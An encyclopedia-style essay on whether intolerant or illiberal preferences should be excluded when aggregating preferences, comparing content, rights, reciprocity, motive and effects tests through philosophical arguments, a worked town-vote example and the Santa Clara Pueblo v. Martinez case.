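# Which preferences count as intolerant or illiberal

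## Why anyone would leave a preference out of the count

An intolerant preference is a wish to see people or practices suppressed, rather than put up with, because one objects to them. An illiberal preference is one that, if satisfied, would deny some people a basic liberty or equal standing, though people disagree about which liberties are basic. Moral philosophers, welfare economists and democratic theorists debate how a group should turn its members' preferences into one decision, and whether every preference should count. Many writers hold that intolerant and illiberal preferences should not. Judges and survey researchers have had to decide which preferences are intolerant or illiberal, and so, more recently, have companies that ask the public how AI systems should behave.

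Aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one collective ranking or decision. Voters do it in an election, and an economist does it when she adds up the gains and losses from a new road. A majority vote uses only which option each person prefers, whereas a sum of gains and losses also uses how much each person cares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no way of combining several people's rankings of three or more options satisfies five conditions that each look reasonable. Aggregation is therefore contested even when nobody objects to any of the preferences. A preference filter is an additional rule that removes or discounts some preferences before or during aggregation.

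Giving everyone's preferences equal weight is a large part of what makes voting look fair. It is also a large part of the appeal of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The argument against excluding any preference is that doing so sacrifices some of that equality and gives whoever decides power over the people who hold the preference. The argument for excluding some preferences starts from cases in which equal weight leads to an appalling outcome.

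### The prejudiced majority

The best known of these cases comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He imagined a society with a racial minority that does the other citizens no particular harm and may even benefit them mildly. The others are so prejudiced that merely knowing the minority is there distresses them, and someone proposes to remove it. Attempts to change the majority's feelings would be slow and would probably fail. Williams gave no figures, but suppose that 900 people would each gain 1 unit of well-being from the removal of 10 people, who would each lose 50. The gains come to 900 and the losses to 500, so removal raises the total by 400, and a utilitarian who counts every feeling, prejudiced or not, has to favour it.

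Williams thought that a utilitarian had good reason not to count these feelings at all. By utilitarian standards the majority's distress is irrational, since it rests on a prejudice and not on any harm. A consistent utilitarian would discount such a feeling in himself, so he should also discount it in his calculations about society. This is already a preference filter, and Williams saw that it would exclude more than prejudice. In another of his examples, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth himself; if he refuses, all twenty die. If shooting is the better course because fewer people die, then Jim's horror at doing it is also irrational by utilitarian standards, and the rule that excludes the bigot's unease excludes Jim's horror too. Williams was attacking utilitarianism and was content to leave it with this problem. Anyone who wants a filter has to deal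 with it, because a rule designed with bigots in mind may also exclude scruples that most people respect.

Giving extra weight to heavy losses or to the worst off would not fix the count, although a large enough weight would make the 10 win. The economist Amartya Sen showed why with a comparison that the legal scholar Howard Chang retells in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). Two people, the first poorer than the second, start with well-being levels of 4 and 10 (the figures are only illustrations). In one alternative, the government moves some of the second person's wealth to the first, and the levels become 7 and 8. In the other, the government transfers nothing but lets the first person torture the second, which the first enjoys, and the levels again become 7 and 8. Any method based only on levels of well-being, which economists call welfarist, must rank the two alternatives equally,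 however much weight it puts on equality or on the worst off. To prefer redistribution to torture, one has to consider where the satisfaction comes from, which welfarist methods exclude.

### Hare's reply and Chang's answer

Not every utilitarian excludes such preferences. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams, R. M. Hare accepted that, in principle, a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around ought to be satisfied if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved. He denied that this matters in practice, because it was obvious to him that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. He also argued that a torturer's pleasure is normally smaller than the victim's pain, that a sadist can often find a substitute or a cure, and that letting him have his way has enormous side effects.

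This reply relies on Hare's distinction between two levels of moral thinking. At the everyday level, people need general principles that they can learn young and apply under stress, and Hare wanted educators to implant these so firmly that nobody could break them without repugnance. The other level is calm, fully informed reflection on particular cases, which is useful mainly for choosing the principles. Our horror at the Nazi example belongs to the everyday level, where it serves us well. But we didn't form it by thinking about fantastic cases, so Hare doesn't treat it as evidence about them.

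Chang answers that the case requires only a large majority, not a fantastically strong desire. Removal raises the total whenever the number of people in the majority, multiplied by what each gains, exceeds the number in the minority multiplied by what each loses. In the example, each victim loses 50 times what each bigot gains, so any majority more than 50 times the size of the minority is enough. If each bigot's gain is only a hundredth of a unit, the equivalent of a passing irritation, removing the same 10 people raises the total once the majority passes 50,000. However weak the preference, a large enough majority will produce this result. Such ratios exist in real societies. In a country of ten million with a minority of one thousand, each member of the majority need gain only about one ten-thousandth of what each victim loses.

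The arithmetic is right only if each member of the majority still comes out ahead after the side effects, and a defender of Hare could argue that they might not. If the expulsion leaves most citizens afraid that their own group will be next, and the fear outweighs the relief, then a larger majority means a greater loss. But this reply makes the wrongness of expulsion depend on how safe the majority feels, and it is easy to imagine a majority that feels perfectly safe. Chang objects in a similar way to Hare's later suggestion that it is better to push institutions towards getting people to abandon harmful desires, arguing that we would oppose genocide even if we knew that the desires behind it could never change.

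His second point against Hare is closer to ordinary politics. When the arguments for and against a policy are nearly balanced, counting the satisfaction of hostile preferences as a benefit could decide the outcome. Racial segregation, a tariff, an immigration quota or a law against homosexuality could realistically win by a small margin this way.

Discounting bigoted preferences also protects a minority only if few enough people hold them. If the 900 bigots' gains count at a tenth of their value, they total 90 and the minority stays, but it would have to leave a city where more than 5,000 people shared the prejudice. Chang therefore holds that a liberal theory has to exclude such satisfactions entirely, since any fixed discount only raises the number of bigots needed to force the minority out.

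### Laundering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin (1995), in *Laundering Preferences*, gave this operation its usual name. He argued that one should see whether dirty preferences can be cleaned before giving up on preferences altogether and turning to rights. He distinguished two kinds of filter. An output filter rules out certain options whatever people want, as most constitutional rights do. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the count. A constitutional ban on expulsion is an output filter that protects the 10 from removal, but the 900 may still bring their prejudice to every decision the constitution leaves open, such as where to close a school or reroute a bus. An input filter would keep that prejudice out of those decisions too.

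Goodin had another objection to relying on rights alone. People often justify rights by saying that they protect a private sphere, in which a person's acts concern nobody else. But nearly every act affects somebody. John Stuart Mill knew this, and he defined the private sphere by the interests that ought to count as rights. Using the sphere to justify the rights is then circular. Goodin also thought that a state insults its citizens if it considers a wish to degrade them at all, even if that wish is outweighed.

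He admitted that few if any existing institutions filter inputs. A ballot does not record why the voter marked it. Courts come closer to filtering inputs, because judges have to give reasons. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the United States Supreme Court held that a state could not take a child from her divorced mother because the mother had married a man of another race. Society's prejudice was real, but the Court refused to give it legal effect.

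Goodin offered five grounds for laundering preferences, which he meant to be acceptable to someone who believes in respecting them. People's choices may misreport what they want, for instance because they lack information. People may agree, or be disposed to agree, to give up their own meddling wishes if others give up theirs. A person may wish he did not have a certain desire, as someone ashamed of a prejudice does. Or a desire may depend on something that satisfying it would destroy. For example, a sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's dignity, so his pleasure requires public policy to uphold that dignity. These four grounds all depend on facts about the person who holds the preference, and they may not exclude the preferences of a well-informed, unashamed bigot who would refuse any such agreement.

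The fifth ground comes from the economist John Harsanyi and does not depend on the bigot's psychology. Harsanyi argued that we should care about satisfying other people's preferences out of human sympathy, and that sympathy for one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. In his contribution to *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, he therefore excluded "all clearly antisocial preferences" from the sum, naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This seems the strongest of the five grounds, though it depends the most on being able to tell which preferences are "clearly" antisocial.

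### Dislike, suppression and the denial of a right

Another argument concerns the survival of a tolerant society rather than total well-being. In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper described the paradox of tolerance, in which a society tolerates the intolerant without limit and they may then destroy both it and tolerance. He thought it would be most unwise to suppress intolerant philosophies so long as others can answer them by argument and public opinion can keep them in check. He reserved the right to use force for cases in which their followers refuse argument and reply with "fists or pistols". The note ends less cautiously, by calling for incitement to intolerance to be treated as a crime, like incitement to murder.

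Popper's argument concerns when a society may silence people, so it does not establish which preferences to leave out of the count. Someone who discounts a preference leaves its holder free to speak and vote, but declines to treat the wish as a reason. Williams's majority may be peaceful people who are willing to argue. Harsanyi's view would still give their wish no weight, even though under Popper's restriction nobody should suppress them.

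The word "intolerant" covers at least three attitudes that writers on both questions tend not to distinguish. A woman may dislike street preaching and walk past it. She may want the city to stop it. Or she may want to deny the preachers a right that other citizens keep, such as the right to speak in public. The first attitude does not show intolerance. On the usual definition, which the political theorist Preston King has set out, to tolerate something is to object to it and voluntarily endure it, so people can tolerate only what they dislike.

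Someone can want a practice suppressed without wanting to deny anyone a basic right. A resident who asks the town to ban fireworks wants to stop something other people enjoy, but few people consider setting off fireworks a basic liberty. Someone can also want to deny people a right without disliking them. Chang describes a white man who wishes black people no ill and is pleased when they do well, but is more pleased when other whites do. If he wants law school places allocated according to that preference, he wants to deny some applicants equal standing, even though he feels no hostility towards them.

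In Williams's example, a planner who adds up the discomfort of the 900 will recommend removing the minority, even if none of the 900 asks for this and each would be ashamed to propose it. A filter that excluded only demands for suppression would therefore miss the case that made people want a filter. It also has to deal with the relief the majority would feel at the minority's absence, without treating every dislike as a vice.

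### The boundary problem

Almost everyone would discount the wish to expel a harmless minority. Williams's example is easy because he stipulated that the minority does no harm and that the majority has no grounds except prejudice. Most political disputes are harder because one party asserts a right, and the other denies that it exists or ranks another right above it.

Opponents of a proposed abortion ban say that it would deny women a basic liberty, so they may call the wish for it illiberal. Its supporters say that abortion denies the unborn the most basic right of all, so they can say the same of the wish to permit it. A dispute over banning handguns has the same structure, though in the United States, at least, the political sides are reversed. Owners claim a right to defend themselves, supporters of the ban claim a right to live without the threat of being shot, and each side can accuse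 the other of wanting to take away a basic right. Someone who filters out the wish to ban abortion and counts the wish to ban handguns may have good reasons, but those reasons will depend on a view about which rights people have and which come first, which is what the two sides disagree about. Once an official has removed one side's preference as illiberal, there is little left to decide by aggregating preferences.

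Those who favour filters have noticed parts of this difficulty. Harsanyi treated his exclusions as one case of a wider rule that only legitimate interests count. He credited the rule to the philosopher Leonard Nelson but conceded that Nelson had offered no clear criterion for which interests are legitimate. Chang discusses two legal scholars who would draw the line in different places. Edwin Baker would refuse to count preferences about other people when they deny the equal worth of persons. Larry Alexander also condemns the belief that only heterosexuality is morally proper, though he grants that someone can hold it and still think everyone has equal worth. A preference that rests on this belief could therefore count under Baker's rule but not under Alexander's.

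One of Chang's easy cases is whether "xenophobic preferences" should count as a reason to restrict immigration. The word "xenophobic" nearly settles the question, but a voter who wants fewer immigrants because he fears for his wages would not accept that description. A filter on preferences would need other grounds for deciding whether it fits him. Ronald Dworkin's proposal to set aside preferences about what other people do or get, and John Rawls's idea of the reasonable citizen, both try to supply such grounds without first deciding which side is right.

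## Five tests for an illiberal preference

Dworkin asked what a preference is about, and Rawls asked whether other people could accept what it requires. Other writers have asked whether satisfying it would infringe a right, whether it comes from hostility, or whether it would leave the losing side unable to oppose the winners. These questions give five tests, based on content, reciprocity, rights, motive and effects. The tests often give different results for the same voters, as an invented example shows.

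A town of 100 voters is deciding whether to ban amplified calls to prayer from its mosque. Of the 55 supporters of the ban, 30 mind the noise and 25 dislike Muslims being visible. Of the 45 opponents, 25 want the calls for themselves, and 20 have no personal interest in the calls but want their neighbours to be free to have them. If every preference counts, the ban passes 55 to 45.

### What the preference is about

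In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what one does or gets oneself, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. A white applicant to a law school might favour excluding black applicants because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. The content test treats every external preference as suspect.

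Dworkin defended this test by arguing that external preferences lead to double counting. For example, Ann and Ben want the last place on a course equally badly. A third person has nothing at stake but wants Ann to get it because he prefers people of her sort. If his wish counts, Ann's claim has two supporters to Ben's one, so Ben loses even though Ann needs the place no more than he does. Dworkin thought that counting the third person's wish corrupts the equal treatment that makes utilitarianism appealing.

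H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that leaving the wish out could just as well be called undercounting, since it ignores something the third person cares about. Chang agrees that "double counting" describes the problem only if one has already decided that external preferences should not count. Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

Dworkin's fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Dworkin concluded that a utilitarian, who holds that everyone's preferences weigh the same, cannot be neutral towards a preference that denies this. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions whether counting it would be a contradiction. If the Nazi's preference won, it would be justified by a count that gave Jewish preferences equal weight,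 and the Nazi does not accept that justification. Chang points out that the argument also excludes preferences based on any other rival to utilitarianism, including Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice. He still sides with Dworkin, because a utilitarian who counts political opinions has to carry out popular theories that he thinks are false, at the expense of people who don't share them. This is a good reason for leaving opinions out of a sum of well-being, but it applies equally to tolerant and intolerant opinions.

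In the town, the content test removes the 25 supporters who dislike Muslims being visible. It also removes the 20 opponents who want their neighbours to be free, because their preference is external too. The ban then passes by 30 to 25. If the filter removed only hostile external preferences, the ban would fail by 30 to 45, but Dworkin's argument does not support that filter, because the worshippers gain from their neighbours' goodwill just as Ann gained from the third person's. Harsanyi first excluded malice but counted sympathy, so the ban would fail if the 20 are acting from sympathy. He later accepted Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences, under which the ban would pass.

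The result also depends on which preferences count as personal. Dworkin never defined the "goods" that personal preferences are about, and Chang notes that a broad enough definition would make any external preference personal. Dworkin accepted that people's wish not to come across pornography in public could justify limits on its display, so far as the wish concerned the sexual life they wanted for themselves. One of the 25 could similarly argue that he only wants a street where he doesn't come across Islam, and isn't telling Muslims how to live. If that makes the preferences of all 25 personal, the ban passes by 55 to 25. The 20 could reply that their preferences are personal too, because they want to live in a free town, which would bring the count back to 55 to 45.

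*Pornography* (2015) argues that Dworkin's case against censoring pornography can also support restricting it. Dworkin opposed bans because they satisfy an external preference, the majority's moral disapproval. Feminist critics described pornography as the subordination of women. If they are right, and part of what its consumers want is for women to have a lower standing, then permitting pornography also satisfies an external preference. Women could then claim the protection that Dworkin designed for the consumers.

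### Two men and one book

Filtering out all external preferences can also produce an outcome that nobody wants. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet two modest demands for every set of preferences they might have. One is the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank the first higher. The other is a minimal liberty, under which at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes, such as whether they sleep on their back or their belly.

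His example has two men, one prudish and one lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort at having to read it even more.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd man reads |
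| Lewd man | Prude reads | Lewd man reads | Nobody reads |

The lewd man has the final say over his own reading, so "lewd man reads" ranks above "nobody reads". The prude has the final say over his own reading, so "nobody reads" ranks above "prude reads". But both men prefer "prude reads" to "lewd man reads", so the Pareto principle requires society to rank it higher too. Whichever outcome society chooses, another therefore ranks above it.

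Ignoring the external preferences removes the circle. The lewd man wants to read the book and the prude does not, so the lewd man reads it. Yet both men would have preferred that the prude read it. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle must sometimes give way, even when a preference is unanimous.

Chang replies that a liberal can keep both liberty and the Pareto principle by letting people trade their rights, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed. The prude can promise to read the book if the lewd man promises not to. Each gives up something he was free to keep in return for something he wants more. Sen objected that this always sacrifices the personal preference to the meddling one. Chang answers that each man is choosing between his own preferences, and that overruling him would be paternalistic. Sen also pointed out that the lewd man could hardly make sure the prude read the book,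 but this shows only that the bargain is hard to enforce. If one man refuses to trade because he believes in minding his own business, the two no longer both prefer the trade, all things considered.

Chang therefore proposes to count external preferences when satisfying them benefits everyone, and to ignore them when somebody would lose. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell find it odd that a penny could decide whether these preferences count. They would count if a policy left one person a penny better off and everyone else gained, but not if it left her a penny worse off. Chang answers that in the second case she loses something, however little, to satisfy someone else's wishes about other people. This seems right, but his exception will rarely apply to a political dispute, because someone usually loses. In the town, the ban harms the 25 worshippers, so the exception would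 apply only if the town offered them something they valued more than the loudspeaker.

### Whether any preference is only about oneself

The philosopher Keith Graham doubts the distinction itself. In *Are All Preferences Nosy?* (2000), he argues that an action's moral significance depends on what had to happen to make it possible, as well as on what it causes, and he extends the point to preferences. He thinks we can't explain why "nosy" preferences, which concern other people's affairs, should not count by mentioning only rights and intentions. We must also mention the consequences of acting on them, but then every other preference shares some of the features that make nosy preferences objectionable.

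Both preferences are personal in Dworkin's sense, because the 30 residents who mind the noise care about their own sleep and the 25 worshippers care about their own prayers. But satisfying either preference also determines what other people get, since the residents can have quiet only if the mosque turns off its loudspeaker, and the worshippers can have the calls only if everyone nearby hears them. The worshippers would lose the same thing under a ban whether its supporters wanted to sleep or were prejudiced against them.

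A defender of Dworkin could say that the two groups of supporters still want different things. Double glazing would satisfy the light sleepers, whereas someone who dislikes Muslims being visible would want the ban even if he were deaf. I think this preserves the distinction between personal and external preferences. But it does not answer Graham's question about why the distinction should matter. If the reason for excluding a preference is the burden it places on others, many personal preferences burden others just as much.

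### Whether it would infringe a right

Under the rights test, a preference is suspect if satisfying it would infringe someone else's basic right, regardless of what the preference is or who holds it. Sen's minimal liberty is a weak version of this test. The philosopher Robert Nozick took a stricter view, in which people first exercise their rights and society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. The test's main advantage is that nobody has to find out what voters are thinking. It also protects Williams's minority even from a planner who bears the minority no ill will.

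The test depends on what a preference would do, so it treats everyone who wants the same outcome alike. If religious freedom includes the use of a loudspeaker, the light sleepers' support for the ban is as suspect as the bigots', and the ban fails by 0 to 45. If residents have a basic right to quiet in their homes, the opponents' preferences are suspect, and the ban passes by 55 to 0. If neither is a basic right, the vote stays at 55 to 45. If both are, someone has to rank them, so the list of basic rights and their ranking decide the outcome before the vote.

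Established liberal democracies do not agree on such a list. Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), noted that British law made it a crime to advocate racial prejudice, while the American constitution forbade any such law. A preference for such a law would therefore fail the rights test under the American list but pass it under the British one.

The list is hard to derive from a simpler principle, such as the rule that the law should suppress no conduct unless it harms someone. A British committee on obscenity, chaired by Williams, endorsed this rule in 1979. Dworkin argued that what the rule permits depends on what "harm" means. If it means only damage to people's bodies, property or finances, the rule forbids ordinary planning law. If it includes distress, the rule allows almost any ban, since any conduct that a democracy is likely to criminalise distresses somebody. If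 it includes damage to the cultural environment, opponents of pornography can say that pornography causes such damage.

The committee rejected the idea that people's distress at the mere thought of an act could justify banning it, because that would leave no real liberty. Yet it wanted to ban live sex shows as degrading, even for willing adult audiences. Dworkin could find no good basis for this in the committee's own principles, since such shows would be rare and expensive and could hardly affect the wider culture. He suggested that perhaps the members simply found them intolerable, in which case even people who set out to write a principled list may make exceptions for things they can't stand.

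### Whether others could accept the terms

The reciprocity test comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who hoped to avoid relying on any one religion or philosophy. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he described reasonable people as willing to propose fair terms of cooperation among free and equal persons, and to keep to them. They also accept the "burdens of judgement", his name for the reasons intelligent, informed and well-meaning people disagree about difficult questions. A reasonable person therefore does not assume that those who reject her religion must be stupid or wicked. Rawls held that the state uses its power legitimately only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens may reasonably be expected to endorse. On this test, a preference is suspect if it is for terms that others could not accept as free and equal persons.

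The test is attractive because people can correct a suspect preference by changing what they ask for. Under a rule that silences the mosque but not the church bells, Muslims would have to accept less freedom than their neighbours. As an equal, a Muslim could accept a limit on all loud sound before eight in the morning, even if he disliked it. All 55 supporters have suspect preferences if they ask for the first rule, but none do if they ask for the second. However, a majority can write a rule that looks neutral and burdens only one group. If the town has no church bells or other early-morning noise, the general limit has the same effect as silencing only the mosque.

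Rawls also used "reasonable" to describe people, and this use has drawn more criticism. In *Public justification, political values, and domination*, the philosopher Thomas Besch considers it circular. On his reading, Rawls counts citizens as reasonable only if they can accept certain liberal political values, and those values have authority because all reasonable citizens can accept them. Anyone who cannot accept them has no say, or no equal say, in deciding which conception of justice the state must follow. This group includes violent fanatics, but Besch argues that it also includes respectable people with respectable grounds for rejecting parts of Rawls's view. One could define "reasonable" more broadly, for example as thinking carefully and coherently, but then the values all reasonable people accept might not be liberal.

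Jonathan Quong, a defender of Rawls, defines the unreasonable citizen more narrowly in *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004). For Quong, a citizen is unreasonable if she rejects any of three ideas: that society should be a fair system of cooperation, that citizens are free and equal, or that a free society will always contain reasonable disagreement about how to live. Someone who accepts all three but rejects other parts of Rawls's theory is still reasonable. This answers part of Besch's objection, but a peaceful believer who thinks divine law should settle public questions would probably still count as unreasonable, and so would have no equal say in whether that judgement is fair.

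*On actualist and fundamental public justification in political liberalism* points out that any theory requiring policies to be acceptable to people must specify whose objections count, and will exclude at least the incoherent ones. Critics therefore can't condemn a theory just because it gives some people less influence. They need to say how much inequality is too much. But a preference filter may exclude a large group, and excluding everyone who rejects liberal equality is much harder to defend to the people concerned than excluding incoherent objections.

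### Containing the unreasonable

In *Under Pressure*, the political theorists Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti argue that most supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe are unreasonable in Rawls's sense, because they accept the message that Muslims or Roma, as such, cannot become full members of society. Unlike neo-Nazis, many of these supporters see themselves as guardians of liberal values, so Badano and Nuti call their unreasonableness "unaware". The policies they cite include Switzerland's 2009 ban on building minarets, which they say arguably violates freedom of religion.

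They also say that many of these voters are drawn to particular proposals for their own sake, without connecting them to a wider doctrine. If so, a vote for such a party, or for the minaret ban, is weak evidence that the voter thinks Muslims incapable of citizenship. The same caution should apply to people who vote for a left-wing party that campaigns on the claim that conservative Christians, as such, cannot live by democratic values. The party's message would be unreasonable on the same definition, but some of its voters might support it because of its housing policy.

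Rawls thought that unreasonable doctrines would exist in any free society, and wrote of the practical task of "containing them—like war and disease". Badano and Nuti (2024), in *Politicizing Political Liberalism*, develop this remark into a theory of containment, by which they mean stopping views that conflict with basic liberal democratic values from gaining more influence. They reject heavy reliance on legal bans, such as the one some Germans have urged against the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, because they think it would end up violating the liberal values it was meant to defend. They also reject adopting populists' demands to win back their voters, and excusing those voters because of their economic hardship. They think the response should be proportionate to the threat. Ordinary citizens would have a duty to press unreasonable people to change their minds, parties and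 cities would have their own duties, and the state would keep legal repression to a minimum.

This is milder than removing preferences from the count, since the people concerned keep their votes, but it still depends on sorting preferences. Badano and Nuti want politicians to address the "legitimate grievances" of populist voters and refuse their "illegitimate demands", but a voter who wants less immigration because rents are rising may have both. Their argument for acting before such views become powerful is persuasive when a movement openly denies some citizens equal standing, but much less so when its opponents have to infer that denial from a policy.

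### Why people want it

Harsanyi's exclusion of malice is a motive test. A preference is suspect if it comes from hostility to a group. Of the five tests, this is probably the closest to what people mean by a bigoted preference. In the town, it excludes the preferences of the 25 who dislike Muslims being visible and keeps those of the 20 who want their neighbours to be free. The ban then fails by 30 to 45, a result the content test could not produce.

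A real town, however, would not have these figures, since ballots do not record reasons. Dworkin recognised that a democracy cannot separate the personal and external parts of its citizens' votes, which is a problem for his own test. The law school applicant may want segregation both for his career and out of contempt. A resident may mind the noise, and mind it more because it comes from a mosque, without knowing which reason would be enough on its own.

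The town could ask people for their reasons, but people would soon learn which answers count. If 16 of the 25 hostile supporters said they minded the noise, the ban would pass 46 to 45. Relying on opponents to explain why people supported the ban would let one side decide which of the other side's votes were valid. A useful check is to replace the mosque with an evangelical street preacher, and the 25 hostile supporters with secular progressives who dislike conservative Christians being visible. The numbers are the same, so anyone who would exclude the 25 votes in one case should exclude them in the other.

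Dworkin's solution was to give people rights in matters such as speech and sexual relations, where a majority's decision is likely to rest on external preferences. Judging whole classes of decisions is more practical than examining votes one by one, but it brings back the question of which rights people have.

Even with perfect knowledge of people's motives, a test limited to hostility would miss some cases. A man who wants to ban his neighbours' religion in order to save their souls may feel no hostility towards them. The legal scholar Paul Brest, whom Chang cites, considers it unfair when officials are openly hostile to a minority, and also when they unconsciously give it less sympathy than they give their own group.

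### Whether the losers could reverse it

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked when a just society may restrain an intolerant sect. He thought the sect's members had no right to complain about intolerant treatment, because people can complain only about breaches of principles they accept themselves. But he did not think this gave others a right to suppress them. Rawls held that the tolerant may restrict the sect's freedom only when they sincerely and with good reason believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. He thought they should otherwise leave the sect alone, partly because he expected people who live under a free constitution to become attached to it over time.

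Rawls was writing about restraining people, but the effects test applies a similar idea to preferences. A preference is suspect if satisfying it would stop others from contesting or reversing the result. The test can appeal to people who disagree about religion, abortion or guns, because they can all want another chance if they lose. It also needs only a short list of rights, mainly the rights to vote, speak, organise and go to court. The ban on amplified calls takes away none of these, so all the preferences count and the ban passes by 55 to 45. Its opponents can try to persuade six supporters to change sides before the next vote.

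Some proposals clearly fail the test, such as cancelling elections or taking the vote away from a minority, but applying it more often requires a forecast. Rawls conceded that a sect might be so strong, or growing so fast, that living under a free constitution would not win it over, and said that philosophy alone could not resolve this case. The political scientist Karl Loewenstein, whom Badano and Nuti quote, warned in 1937 that fascists had used democratic freedoms to destroy democracy, so a society that waits for proof of the danger may act too late. Herbert Marcuse, whose argument belongs with the debate over hate speech, wanted to withdraw tolerance much earlier.

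Even good forecasters would raise many false alarms, because most intolerant movements never come near power. Imagine 1,000 such movements, of which 20 would destroy free institutions if left alone, and experts who judge both the dangerous and the harmless ones correctly 90 per cent of the time. They would identify 18 of the 20 dangerous movements but also raise the alarm about 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so about five in every six alarms would be false. A society might accept this if alarms led only to closer scrutiny, but not if they led it to disregard a group's preferences. But either of the two dangerous movements the experts missed might end the democracy. How many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent that is partly a moral question. Forecasters also tend to judge their political opponents more dangerous than their friends.

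The test can also be too lenient. If Muslims were 5 per cent of the town and nobody else cared about them, they would be legally free to campaign against the ban but would never have enough votes to reverse it. A majority can treat a small minority very badly while leaving it free to vote and protest.

### What each test needs to know

To apply the five tests, an official would need very different kinds of information, and would reach different results in the town.

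| Test | What the official needs to know | Result for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Which preferences concern other people's lives, and where a person's own experience ends | Passes 30 to 25, if "personal" has a narrow meaning |
| Rights | Which rights are basic, and which come first when they conflict | Fails if using the loudspeaker is a basic right; passes if it is not, or if a right to quiet outranks it |
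| Reciprocity | Which terms free and equal people could accept, and whose objections matter | Fails if the rule singles out the mosque; may pass as a limit on all loud sound |
| Motive | Each voter's real reasons, and which reason is decisive when there are several | Fails 30 to 45 |
| Effects | Whether the losers will still be able to contest and reverse the result | Passes 55 to 45 |

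## Religious communities that restrict their members, and states that restrict religion

In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez asked the United States federal courts to strike down her tribe's membership rule. She belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe of about 1,350 people in northern New Mexico, and had married a Navajo man in 1941. In 1939, the tribe's council had decided that the children of men who married outsiders would be members, but the children of women who did so would not. It had also refused to naturalise anyone, so her husband could not join the tribe and qualify the children that way.

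According to the Supreme Court's opinion, Martinez's children grew up on the reservation and still lived there as adults. The trial judge found that her daughter Audrey, and others like her, spoke the tribe's language, took part in its life and were culturally Santa Claran "for all practical purposes". But they could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office, and when their mother died they would have no right to inherit her home or even to stay on the reservation.

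### Who was entitled to decide

Martinez first tried to persuade the tribe to change the rule. When that failed, she sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbade tribes to deny anyone under their authority the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge upheld the rule. He thought the people of Santa Clara should decide which traditions would help them survive, since they had to live with the result, and that a court overruling them would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". The appeals court disagreed. It presumed that a distinction by sex was wrong unless the tribe had a compelling reason for it, and found none for a rule that dated only from 1939 and did not reliably identify who was culturally Santa Claran.

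The Supreme Court reversed that decision, with one justice dissenting, without ruling on whether the membership rule was discriminatory. Justice Thurgood Marshall held that the tribe, like other sovereigns, was immune from suit, and that the Act did not let members sue the tribe's governor in federal court either. The only federal remedy in the Act was habeas corpus, which lets people challenge their own detention. Marshall thought Congress had left out other remedies on purpose, because it wanted to let tribes govern themselves as well as protect individuals from them, and it had rejected proposals for wider federal review. Members could still complain to tribal bodies. Justice Byron White, dissenting, replied that one council held both legislative and judicial power at Santa Clara, so Martinez would have to take her complaint to the same council she was complaining about.

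Religion was a disputed part of the tribe's case. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, the tribe's lawyer said that the rule put older custom into writing and was essential to the Pueblo's cultural and religious heritage. The trial judge had found that the rule had no bearing on Pueblo religion. As the appeals court recounted in *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo*, he traced it to customs of descent and residence that followed the father's side, and he accepted that the tribe had a legitimate interest in its economic survival. The Act leaves tribes some religious authority, since it bars them from prohibiting the free exercise of religion but, unlike the Constitution, contains no ban on establishing an official religion.

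The Santa Clara Pueblo repealed the 1939 membership provisions in December 2014, according to *Title 4 Tribal Membership Chapters 25 26* (2025), part of its legal code.

### Restricting members and keeping outsiders out

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished two kinds of claim that a minority can make. An internal restriction limits what the group's own members may do, usually to protect the group from dissent. An external protection, such as the rules on who may buy land in Finland's Åland Islands, limits the power outsiders have over the group. Kymlicka thought liberals should accept external protections that put groups on a more equal footing, and should reject internal restrictions that stop members from questioning or revising their traditions.

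In the Santa Clara dispute, the membership rule restricted the tribe's own women, and the tribe's immunity from suit protected it from federal judges. Granting the protection left the restriction in place. Kymlicka thought the rule violated the members' rights, but he did not conclude that federal courts should strike it down. He compared the tribe to a foreign country, whose laws another government may condemn but is not entitled to replace. He would have allowed outsiders to use force only against gross and systematic abuses such as slavery or genocide. In milder cases, he wanted them to consider how severe the violation was, how much the members agreed about the restriction, and whether dissenters could leave.

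This matters for any preference filter because showing that a preference is illiberal does not show that a particular official should be the one to exclude it. The trial judge could have thought the rule unjust to women and still left the decision to Santa Clara.

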